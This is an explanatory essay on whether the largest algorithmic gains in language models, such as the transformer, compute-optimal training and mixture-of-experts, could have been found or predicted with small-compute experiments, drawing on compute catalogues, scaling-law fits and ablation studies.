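# Were the largest algorithmic gains in AI discoverable through small-scale experiments?

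## What does it mean for an AI advance to be discoverable through small experiments?

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Developers can improve such a model by spending more computation on its training. They can also find better methods and better data, so that the same computation buys more. Five advances of the second kind took their modern form between 2017 and 2022:

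- A transformer is a neural network that relates each word in a passage directly to the others, through an operation called attention, where its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), read word by word and carried a running summary.
- Compute-optimal training means choosing the size of the model and the amount of text so that a fixed budget of computation gives the best predictions.
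- A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so it can grow without a matching growth in arithmetic.
- FlashAttention is a way of computing attention that gives the same answer while moving less data between a chip's fast and slow memory.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare several.

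The largest algorithmic advances made AI systems much cheaper to train or much more useful. It is less clear which of them a researcher with a small budget could have found, or could have recognised as important after finding them. The answer matters beyond the historical record because AI systems that do research can run many small experiments, but nobody can run many of the largest ones.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

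Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approximation, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 5.9×10^23 FLOP. Hardware capacity, by contrast, is the number of operations a machine can perform per second. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second reaches 10^21 FLOP in under twelve days, and one a tenth as fast takes about four months.

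Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats as equivalent. A loss of 2.5 is a perplexity of about 12, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among twelve equally likely tokens. Developers still rely on loss. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's record of loss for 13 models, all tested on the same set of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from those data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

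Loss describes a model after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss therefore does not capture gains from RLHF, which is part of that later stage. It is also comparable only between models tested on the same text.

Loss falls in a regular way as training grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for this regularity, relating loss to model size, data or compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the usual shape as a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For compute C, one common form is

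L(C) = E + a·C^(-α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, a·C^(-α), is the reducible loss, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast it falls. Exponents are small. The first large study of language-model scaling, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put the exponent for compute at about 0.050, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. (Their formula had no irreducible term.)

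People use scaling laws to estimate what a large, expensive training run will achieve before paying for it. A frontier run is one of the largest training runs of its time. In one analysis, the research group Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the five largest by compute when they were released. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though later runs may well have passed it.

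### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often measure a new method's benefit in compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If an innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its CEG is 2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who used it for improvements made after pretraining.

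A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function f of compute. Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. If both methods follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the function has a simple form. Let the old method's reducible loss be a·C^(-α) and the new one's b·C^(-β). Equal performance means

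a·C^(-α) = b·(C/f)^(-β)

Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)·C^α, and taking the β-th root gives C/f = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β). Solving for f yields

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1-α/β)

When the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant, so the advance is scale-invariant. On a logarithmic plot, the new method's line runs parallel to the old one's. When the exponents differ, the advance is scale-dependent. If β is larger than α, the new line is steeper and the gain grows with compute, and if β is smaller, the gain shrinks.

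When β is 0.10, the factor (a/b)^(1/β) is the tenth power of a/b, so a method that lowers reducible loss by only 7% at every scale has about the same effect as doubling compute. Small differences in loss are therefore worth a lot of money, but they are also easy to confuse with noise.

Suppose α is 0.075 and β is 0.10, close to the 0.067 and 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and transformers. The exponent on C is then 1 - 0.075/0.10 = 0.25, so every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A 6-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP would become a 60-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP. The table compares this method with a scale-invariant one that has the same gain at 10^15 FLOP, and with one whose gain grows at the same rate but which starts out worse than the old method.

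| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain that grows from 6 | Constant gain of 6 | Gain that grows from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 10^16 | 11 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 10^17 | 19 | 6 | 0.95 |
| 10^19 | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| 10^23 | 600 | 6 | 30 |

A researcher who compares the methods only at 10^15 FLOP sees a 6-fold gain and cannot tell the first column of gains from the second. Comparing them at 10^15, 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP is enough to distinguish the two. Running the old method at all three scales takes about a millionth of the compute of one run at 10^23 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the general point that one test at one scale would be enough for an advance known to be scale-independent, whereas a scale-dependent advance calls for tests at many scales.

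All this holds only if the trend continues, and a forecast over six orders of magnitude is sensitive to the slope. If the researcher had measured a slope of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the predicted gain at 10^23 FLOP would be about 240, and with a slope of 0.30 it would be about 1,500. The gain also depends on which method's compute is fixed at 10^23 FLOP. The figure of 600 assumes that the old method uses 10^23 FLOP, and the new method matches it with about 1.7×10^20. If the new method uses 10^23 FLOP instead, the old method would need about 5,000 times as much compute to match it.

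*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes constant gains as more common than improvements in the exponent. Gains can also fade with scale, and whether they do may depend on a single setting. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares a new optimiser, ADANA, with the standard AdamW. Optimisers are the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. ADANA's advantage shrank as scale grew, but after the experimenters raised one setting from 0.75 to 0.85, the advantage grew with scale instead.

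CEG is a poor measure of some of the five advances. As Gundlach and colleagues note, FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its gain is zero by a strict FLOP count. Patel and Han (2026) argue more broadly, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, that much model research, including mixture-of-experts and FlashAttention, mainly made larger amounts of compute usable by removing limits of memory, speed and stability. A small experiment may provide little evidence about a limit that only a large run would hit.

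### Four meanings of "discoverable"

Someone who says that researchers discovered an advance on small models could be answering any of these questions:

- Where did anyone first try the idea?
- Did it beat the old method there?
- Could a series of small runs have predicted its gain at large scale?
- Where did somebody finally confirm that gain?

The answers often differ for the same advance. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule for compute-optimal training from hundreds of smaller runs, but confirming it took a run of nearly 6×10^23 FLOP. That run trained Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens from the calculation above. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* reports that Chinchilla outperformed much larger models that had used the same compute.

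An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that RLHF and reasoning training (reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering) would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The ideas could have arisen, or did arise, at small scale, but on this account researchers had to scale up to see whether they worked.

The same essay describes the reverse failure as common, quoting Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In these cases the small-scale gain is real but does not carry over. Sometimes the apparent gain comes from careless comparison. Researchers long thought SGD, a simple optimiser, inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found only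 a very small gap under the right settings. A new method has to beat a well-tuned old one, and differences in tuning can hide a modest gain at small scale. Forethought argues that scale helps with this problem, since by now even a badly built transformer would keep enough of its advantage to obviously beat an LSTM.

An advance can be predictable even if it does worse than the old method in every small experiment. The method in the last column of the table does worse at 10^15, 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, so a researcher who kept only the methods that won at those scales would drop it. Yet the gain rises by the same factor at each step, and a researcher who plotted the three points would forecast a 30-fold gain at 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt at small scale and help at large scale, though they give no example. To find one, researchers would need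 to make a habit of looking at slopes, which takes little more work than looking at scores.

The fact that an idea was found on a small model is weak evidence by itself. In judging cheap research, it matters most whether small experiments can predict the idea's value at large scale, because an idea whose value nobody can foresee still has to wait for someone to pay for the large run.

### Small by which standard?

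A small experiment uses a small fraction of the compute of a frontier run, but frontier runs keep getting larger. If their compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run in the world will be a thousandth the size of a frontier run a little over four years later. Many experiments that look tiny today used a substantial share of the compute available to a leading laboratory at the time.

Whether an experiment counts as small depends on when it was run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. That cap is very low by today's standard, but GPT-2 was a large model in 2019, so an innovation that needed the whole allowance would have required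 a large experiment then.

Comparing the compute behind a 2017 discovery with the frontier of 2017 tests whether an outsider with modest means could have made it then, while comparing it with today's frontier tests whether a present-day laboratory could make thousands of discoveries of the same size. Barnett's figures also cover the total compute used to develop an innovation, which can be far more than any one run took because development can involve hundreds of small runs.

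### Why the answer matters

A training run the size of Grok 4's uses as much compute as about 50 million runs at 10^19 FLOP, the upper end of the scale at which Patel and Han did their own experiments. No human team could design and interpret that many experiments, but AI systems perhaps could. If small runs reliably show which ideas are useful, small automated experiments could drive most software progress, meaning improvement from better algorithms and data with the hardware held fixed. Whether this is possible is one of the main disputes about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware.

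Much then depends on what kind of advance remains to be found. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could simply test. But they warn that the gains they measured from better data in small models may matter less in large ones, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Past advances may also be a skewed sample. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing, and that with fixed compute, they or an AI system might develop methods that make better use of small runs.

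Governments considering limits on compute face the same uncertainty. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits to compute scaling may slow it substantially, because they would hinder both the discovery and the use of scale-dependent advances. These conclusions are compatible because Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues weight them by the compute they save. A cap could allow half the innovations on Barnett's list and still prevent most of the compute savings.

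## How much compute did the inventors of the main advances use?

Barnett's catalogue is the broadest record of how much compute inventors used. It starts with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their training in unusual detail. Barnett listed the pretraining innovations in these models and their predecessors, then found the paper that introduced each one. For each paper, Barnett estimated the compute the researchers used to train every model, including variants trained only for comparison, and added up the results.

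Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute to develop, and eight of those nine only rearrange a calculation without changing its answer. The other 27 took from about 2×10^18 FLOP, for a memory-saving way of computing attention, to 3.85×10^23 FLOP, for training models to predict several tokens at once. Among these 27, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, because computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

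The compute used to develop the typical innovation more than doubled each year, but the compute used in frontier training runs grew faster. If Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year is right, the typical innovation's compute has roughly halved each year as a fraction of a frontier run's. This comparison is rough because the two trends cover somewhat different periods.

The table gives the catalogue's entries for four of the five advances introduced earlier and for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing the data that attention keeps in memory. RLHF is missing because Barnett counted only pretraining.

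| Innovation | Date | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Largest run of that year (FLOP, rough) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0×10^19 | 1.2×10^21 (translation only) | 1/30 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | 1.05×10^23 | 4×10^24 | 1/40 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2×10^20 | 4×10^24 | 1/6,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | 1.19×10^23 | 10^26 | 1/800 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | 1.56×10^23 | 10^26 | 1/600 |

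The figures in the fourth column are estimates. Those for 2022 and 2024 are extrapolated back from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025 using Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. That growth rate starts in 2020, so the 2017 figure is instead for the system that used the most training compute in the transformer paper's own comparison. The largest run of 2017 in any field was probably a game-playing system that used much more compute, which would make the transformer's share smaller.

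Barnett's total for Chinchilla is too low. It is less than a fifth of the 5.9×10^23 FLOP used to train the Chinchilla model itself, so it must leave out the large run that confirmed the rule. Adding that run brings the total to about 7×10^23 FLOP, or about a sixth of the compute used in the largest training run of 2022. The DeepSeekMoE row overstates the compute used to invent mixture-of-experts, because DeepSeek was refining an idea that researchers had used for years.

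### What a cap on compute would have stopped

Barnett used the catalogue to estimate that about half of the innovations, including the transformer and FlashAttention, would have fitted under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. Chinchilla and the two DeepSeek innovations would have far exceeded that cap.

The innovations that would remain under a compute cap are mostly old or used very little compute. All seven entries above 10^23 FLOP date from 2022 or later, and a cap low enough to exclude the half of the list that used the most compute would exclude all eight entries from 2024. This could mean that the remaining ideas need bigger experiments. It could also mean that researchers with more chips run bigger experiments because they can, and Barnett finds that the compute used for an innovation rises with the hardware its inventors had. The catalogue isn't enough to tell these explanations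 apart. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute, for example by stopping unpromising runs earlier, so a cap would probably prevent fewer innovations than the count suggests.

A cap could also be a budget that renews regularly, such as Barnett's example of 10^21 FLOP a month. The FlashAttention experiments would fit into one month of that budget, while the Chinchilla experiments, even without the confirming run, would take almost nine years.

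Barnett finds that a limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half the list. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, eight of them could repeat every run in the transformer paper in under an hour and a half, and the DeepSeekMoE experiments in about six months, though both would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed. But the hardware limit would have ruled out at least five of the nine innovations with negligible FLOP, which a cap on total operations would have allowed. These five used more hardware than eight H100s provide because their inventors had to show that a method for spreading work over many chips worked on many chips.

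If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses non-negligible compute will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

### Eight chips and twelve hours

The transformer is the most important advance in the catalogue, and its inventors reported their compute use in some detail. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out to replace recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which leave much of a parallel chip idle because they read one word at a time. Attention lets the chip work on all the words at once.

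The team, most of whom worked at Google, trained their models on a single machine with eight P100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. The smaller "base" model took 12 hours to train, and the "big" model took three and a half days. They tested both on translation using BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares their results with those of the strongest competing single model, a mixture-of-experts model, and the strongest competing system of any kind, an ensemble that combines the outputs of several models.

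| System | English–German BLEU | Compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rival | 26.03 | 2.0×10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2×10^20 |
| Best rival ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7×10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3×10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 2.3×10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3×10^19 |

The base model beat the ensemble on English–German translation with about a twenty-third of the compute. Ensembles use a lot of compute to gain a fraction of a point, so the single-model rival is the fairer comparison. It used six times as much compute as the base model and scored 1.3 points lower.

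On English–French, however, which had eight times as many training sentences, the base model scored below every rival on the list, and only the big model beat them. A team that had tried only the base model on French and looked only at its score might have dropped the idea. But the rivals had used at least 30 times as much compute as the base model, so a team that compared scores at equal compute would have had good reason to try a larger model.

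Compute estimates like these are probably accurate only to within a factor of two or so. The figure for the big model implies that the chips ran at about nine-tenths of their rated speed for three and a half days, which is optimistic. By the team's own figures, the two big models, one for each language pair, together took 4.6×10^19 FLOP, which is more than Barnett's total for the whole paper.

All of these amounts are tiny by today's standards. One H100 at its rated speed would finish the base model's 3.3×10^18 FLOP in under an hour, and a training run the size of Grok 4's uses about 150 million times as much compute.

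In 2017 and 2018, eight P100s was a lot of hardware for many researchers. *Tensorized Self-Attention* (2018), which proposed a variant of attention, used fewer chips because its authors couldn't get enough for the standard setup. They cited a report from users of the transformer's public code that training on four P100s instead of eight lowered the score by more than one BLEU point, even with more total chip time. The base transformer had beaten its rivals in translation into German by about one point. Their own four-chip model still reached about 27, so half the hardware would probably have been enough to see that the transformer worked, but the result might have been easier to ignore.

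Tuning also took a lot of compute. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) studied how to set up the new model for English-to-Czech translation. Its experiments took about four years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used here), around 50 times as much as one big transformer, though on different chips. The study found that larger batches, with more text processed at each training step, improved translations and sped up training. It advised researchers to use as many GPUs as possible on one experiment at a time. This advice favours those with more hardware, even when total compute is the same.

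### Sorting advances by how they scale

The compute used for the transformer paper shows the scale at which the idea first worked, but most of the benefit came later, in much larger models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, researchers at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory classified seven advances as compute-dependent or compute-independent, which correspond to scale-dependent and scale-invariant. They also used published results to estimate each advance's compute-equivalent gain.

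| Advance | What it does | Class | Estimated CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | Scale-dependent | 20–50 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses only a few sub-networks for each token | Scale-dependent | 7–11 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some of the earlier ones | Scale-dependent | 4.8–7 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored data among attention's parallel parts | Scale-dependent | 1 (about 12 times faster at generating text) |
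| Rotary position embedding | Encodes how far apart tokens are | Scale-invariant | 1.7 |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales signals inside the network | Scale-invariant | 1.67 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data between memories | Scale-invariant | 1 (2–4 times faster in practice) |

The large gains are all in the scale-dependent class, and the authors conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. But the estimates are rough, and some look too high. Both ends of the transformer's range come from comparisons with ensembles. Against the best single competing models, the same calculation gives a gain of about 5 or 6, though the true gain was larger because the transformers also scored higher in those comparisons.

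The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3 with that used to train Llama 3.1. The authors acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. The lower figure for sparse attention is a saving in time per training step multiplied by a saving in model size. This probably counts the same saving twice, because a smaller model already takes less time per step.

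Even perfect estimates would not settle the classification, because a single number for each advance cannot show whether its gain grows with compute. The authors rely mostly on arguments about mechanism. They argue that the transformer's attention overhead is impractical at low compute, and cite a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. For text, however, Forethought notes that Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold gain over LSTMs at the bottom of the range, only about 10^15 FLOP, and a larger gain as compute grew. The transformer's gain depends on scale, but a small experiment would still have shown it.

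### The tests at 50 and 110 million parameters

The Chicago team also ran its own experiments, training scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and adding one advance at a time to a plain baseline. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size version of their code needs to finish training. To get the CEG, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps each modified model took to reach the baseline's final loss. If a modified model never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target and counted the steps the baseline had needed to reach it.

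| Change to the baseline | CEG at about 50 million parameters | CEG at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention hurt the smaller model and came close to breaking even in the larger one. The authors interpret this as a sign that these advances depend on scale. The direction of the change fits that interpretation, but the evidence is thin. Judging by its size and training time, the larger model used perhaps two to five times the compute of the smaller one, and a trend over so short a range is weak evidence about models that use millions of times more. The gains from layer normalisation and rotary embedding fell over the same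 range. If those changes are more than noise, these advances also depend on scale, but become less useful as it increases.

Some of the numbers also conflict with each other. At 110 million parameters, the model with sparse attention had a lower final loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542). By the team's own definition, its CEG should be at least 1, but they report 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, by a smaller margin. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already clearly useful at that size. That would be a steeper rise than the team reports, and a small experiment would have revealed the benefit.

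Training loss also doesn't measure the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is that a finished model generates text faster. An attention layer contains several parallel units, called heads, and each normally stores its own data about the earlier text. Multi-query attention makes them share one copy, which divides the amount of stored data by the number of heads, so the chip has less to fetch for each new token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the method made long passages practical to process, with some loss of quality. A researcher could calculate the memory saving by hand and would need a small training run only to check how much quality suffers. In the inventor's 2019 test on English–German translation, there was almost no loss of quality and text generation was about 12 times as fast.

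The team did not implement mixture-of-experts or compare transformers with LSTMs, so the experiments leave out the two advances with the largest estimated gains.

### Did the largest advances need large compute?

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, drew a stronger conclusion from this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that historically the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate", and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. Josephson attributed perhaps 99% of past gains to scale-dependent advances.

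That percentage depends heavily on how one counts. The low ends of the paper's three large scale-dependent estimates multiply to about 670, and the two scale-invariant ones multiply to about 2.8. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to divide credit by logarithms, which gives the scale-dependent advances about 86%. That is still most of the credit, but it leaves much more than 1% for the scale-invariant advances.

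The claim about development is harder to defend. Critics of the essay replied that what they saw as its three largest advances, the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, were all first shown to work in runs of around 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 at its rated speed performs that many operations in a little under three hours. The translation results broadly support the critics' claim. The transformer's two models used 3.3×10^18 and 2.3×10^19 FLOP, and the competing mixture-of-experts model used 2.0×10^19 for German, though six times that for French. The inventors may well have seen the first signs of success in even smaller runs.

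A later version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* accepts much of this. The Chicago team explain that their classes describe where an advance's main benefits are confirmed and realised, and that scale-dependent innovations "may often be first identified during smaller-scale experiments." They therefore no longer claim that scale is needed to develop these advances, only that it is needed to validate them.

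The critics' more important argument was that a gain can vary with scale and still be predictable from small runs. Neither the paper nor the essay tested this, since neither fitted a curve to small runs and checked it against a large one. The critics also conceded that gains from the methods laboratories now keep secret may be harder to predict from small runs than gains from published methods.

Josephson had anticipated part of this argument. Tom Davidson, whose work introduced the idea of compute-equivalent gain, had suggested that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and pointed out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs near the frontier are possible. Josephson called this a fair point but answered that the meaning of "small" has changed, since a leading laboratory may now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. He suspects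 that these mid-sized experiments are enough to identify promising scale-dependent advances without constant frontier runs.

A hundred H100s running for a week at their rated speed perform about 6×10^22 operations. That is 1,500 times Barnett's total for the transformer paper, but about one eight-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. If Josephson is right about the scale required, an AI system looking for the next large advance would need larger experiments than those of 2017, but not frontier runs. A laboratory with enough compute for one Grok 4 could instead run about 8,000 experiments of this size. Whether that is enough depends on how many ideas fail for each one that works.

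Large laboratories already appear to test ideas in stages. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale and take those that still work into larger experiments. He hoped that automation could make this search 100 times faster. The practice suggests that small runs are informative, but that Google does not trust them enough to skip the later stages.

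### What published costs leave out

All of these figures cover only published experiments. Barnett warns that they omit failed attempts and early exploration, which may have used a lot of compute. A note in the transformer paper is direct evidence of such unpublished work. It credits one author, Niki Parmar, with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", and two others with replacing the team's original code, which greatly improved the results. The published comparisons can include only a fraction of that work.

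Nobody knows how large the hidden part was. If the team used ten times Barnett's estimate, the total would be 4×10^20 FLOP. That is a third of what the most compute-intensive translation system of 2017 used, and well beyond most university groups at the time, but less than a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The hidden compute could therefore determine whether an outsider was able to invent the transformer in 2017, but it hardly affects whether a laboratory today could run thousands of searches of that size.

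Barnett's figure for the transformer also leaves out the compute used in earlier work. Others had already used attention alongside recurrent networks, and the transformer's inventors also took layer normalisation, the Adam optimiser and a method of splitting words into pieces from previous papers. Barnett lists the word-splitting method separately, at 9×10^18 FLOP, but does not add it to the transformer's total. An automated researcher starting today could use all of these methods without redoing the work, so leaving them out is reasonable when estimating the compute needed for the next step. It is less reasonable when estimating the compute needed for a long series of steps, because every step in the series uses some.

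Later validation can take far more compute than the original discovery. The paper that introduced rotary position embedding in 2021 used about 10^20 FLOP. Two years later, researchers at Meta used about 100 times as much in a paper that raised one of the method's settings so that models could handle longer texts. DeepSeek's researchers used 8.6×10^22 FLOP to validate for themselves fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides. That was about a third more than the method's inventors had used. The catalogue includes such follow-up work only if someone wrote it up and the developers of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 cited it.

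Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but they can also overstate how much researchers needed. Some of the runs in each paper were meant to set a record or satisfy reviewers, and a researcher who only wanted to know whether the idea worked could have stopped sooner. For example, the big transformer took seven times the compute of the base model, which had already beaten every previously published model at English-to-German translation.

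The choice of examples probably matters more than any of these corrections. The catalogue contains only ideas that succeeded and that two open developers adopted. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek produced five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. The transformer and mixture-of-experts are an even more selective group, because people discuss them for their large gains. A large gain stands out from the noise in a small experiment, so researchers are likely to find the largest advances early and with little compute. A method that saves 10% of compute is much harder to detect in a small run. Closed laboratories, which run many of the largest experiments, may by now depend on many such methods, and they do not publish how much compute they used to find them.

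## How much of past progress came from advances whose gains grow with compute?

Counting innovations gives a method that saves 10% of compute the same weight as the transformer. To weigh advances by the compute they saved, researchers need an estimate of the total saving and a way to divide it among the advances. The best-known estimate of the total comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho and colleagues inferred that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Gundlach and colleagues, who quote the figure for 2012 to 2023, then tried to work out where the gain came from.

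### How Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models rather than running old and new methods side by side. For about 231 of the models, they had the loss on a standard test text, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the publication date, which were all the data they needed. The test texts were two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers had long used.

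They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann's team had fitted in the Chinchilla work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is again the irreducible loss, while N counts a model's parameters and D counts the tokens in its training text. The remaining letters are constants that the team fitted to its data. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

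N_eff = N·e^(g·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(h·(Y − Y₀))

The formula treats a later model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it actually was. Fitting it gives the growth rates g and h that best explain why later models outperform earlier ones of the same size. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years.

The team compared about 90 versions of this model by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. At roughly this pace, a 22,000-fold gain, or a little over 14 doublings, would take nine or ten years.

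Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. They also assumed that progress depends only on the date, although compute grew over time too. Three of their alternative versions let the scaling exponents vary and predicted the left-out models nearly as well. The data therefore cannot show whether progress came from a steady stream of new improvements or from a few that become more valuable as compute grows.

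The choice matters a lot for the transformer. Ho and colleagues modeled it as multiplying the loss by a constant, and estimated that this cut the loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times more compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). A constant factor doesn't change the exponents, so the estimated gain hardly varies with scale, rising from 6.6 times at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 times at 10^25. By these estimates, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and many other improvements must account for the rest.

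### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for those other improvements with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it performs. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. For each variant they retuned the learning rate, which sets how much the model's parameters change at each training step. They then compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

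| Newer component | Older component | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation (the function each unit applies to its input) | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
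| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Every gain is less than twofold, and the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate ones. The team built a "retro" transformer with the older activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

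They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it wouldn't fit, so swapping only the engine overstates how much engines have improved. The effect is probably real, but its size depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many runs. When the team compared individual training curves instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

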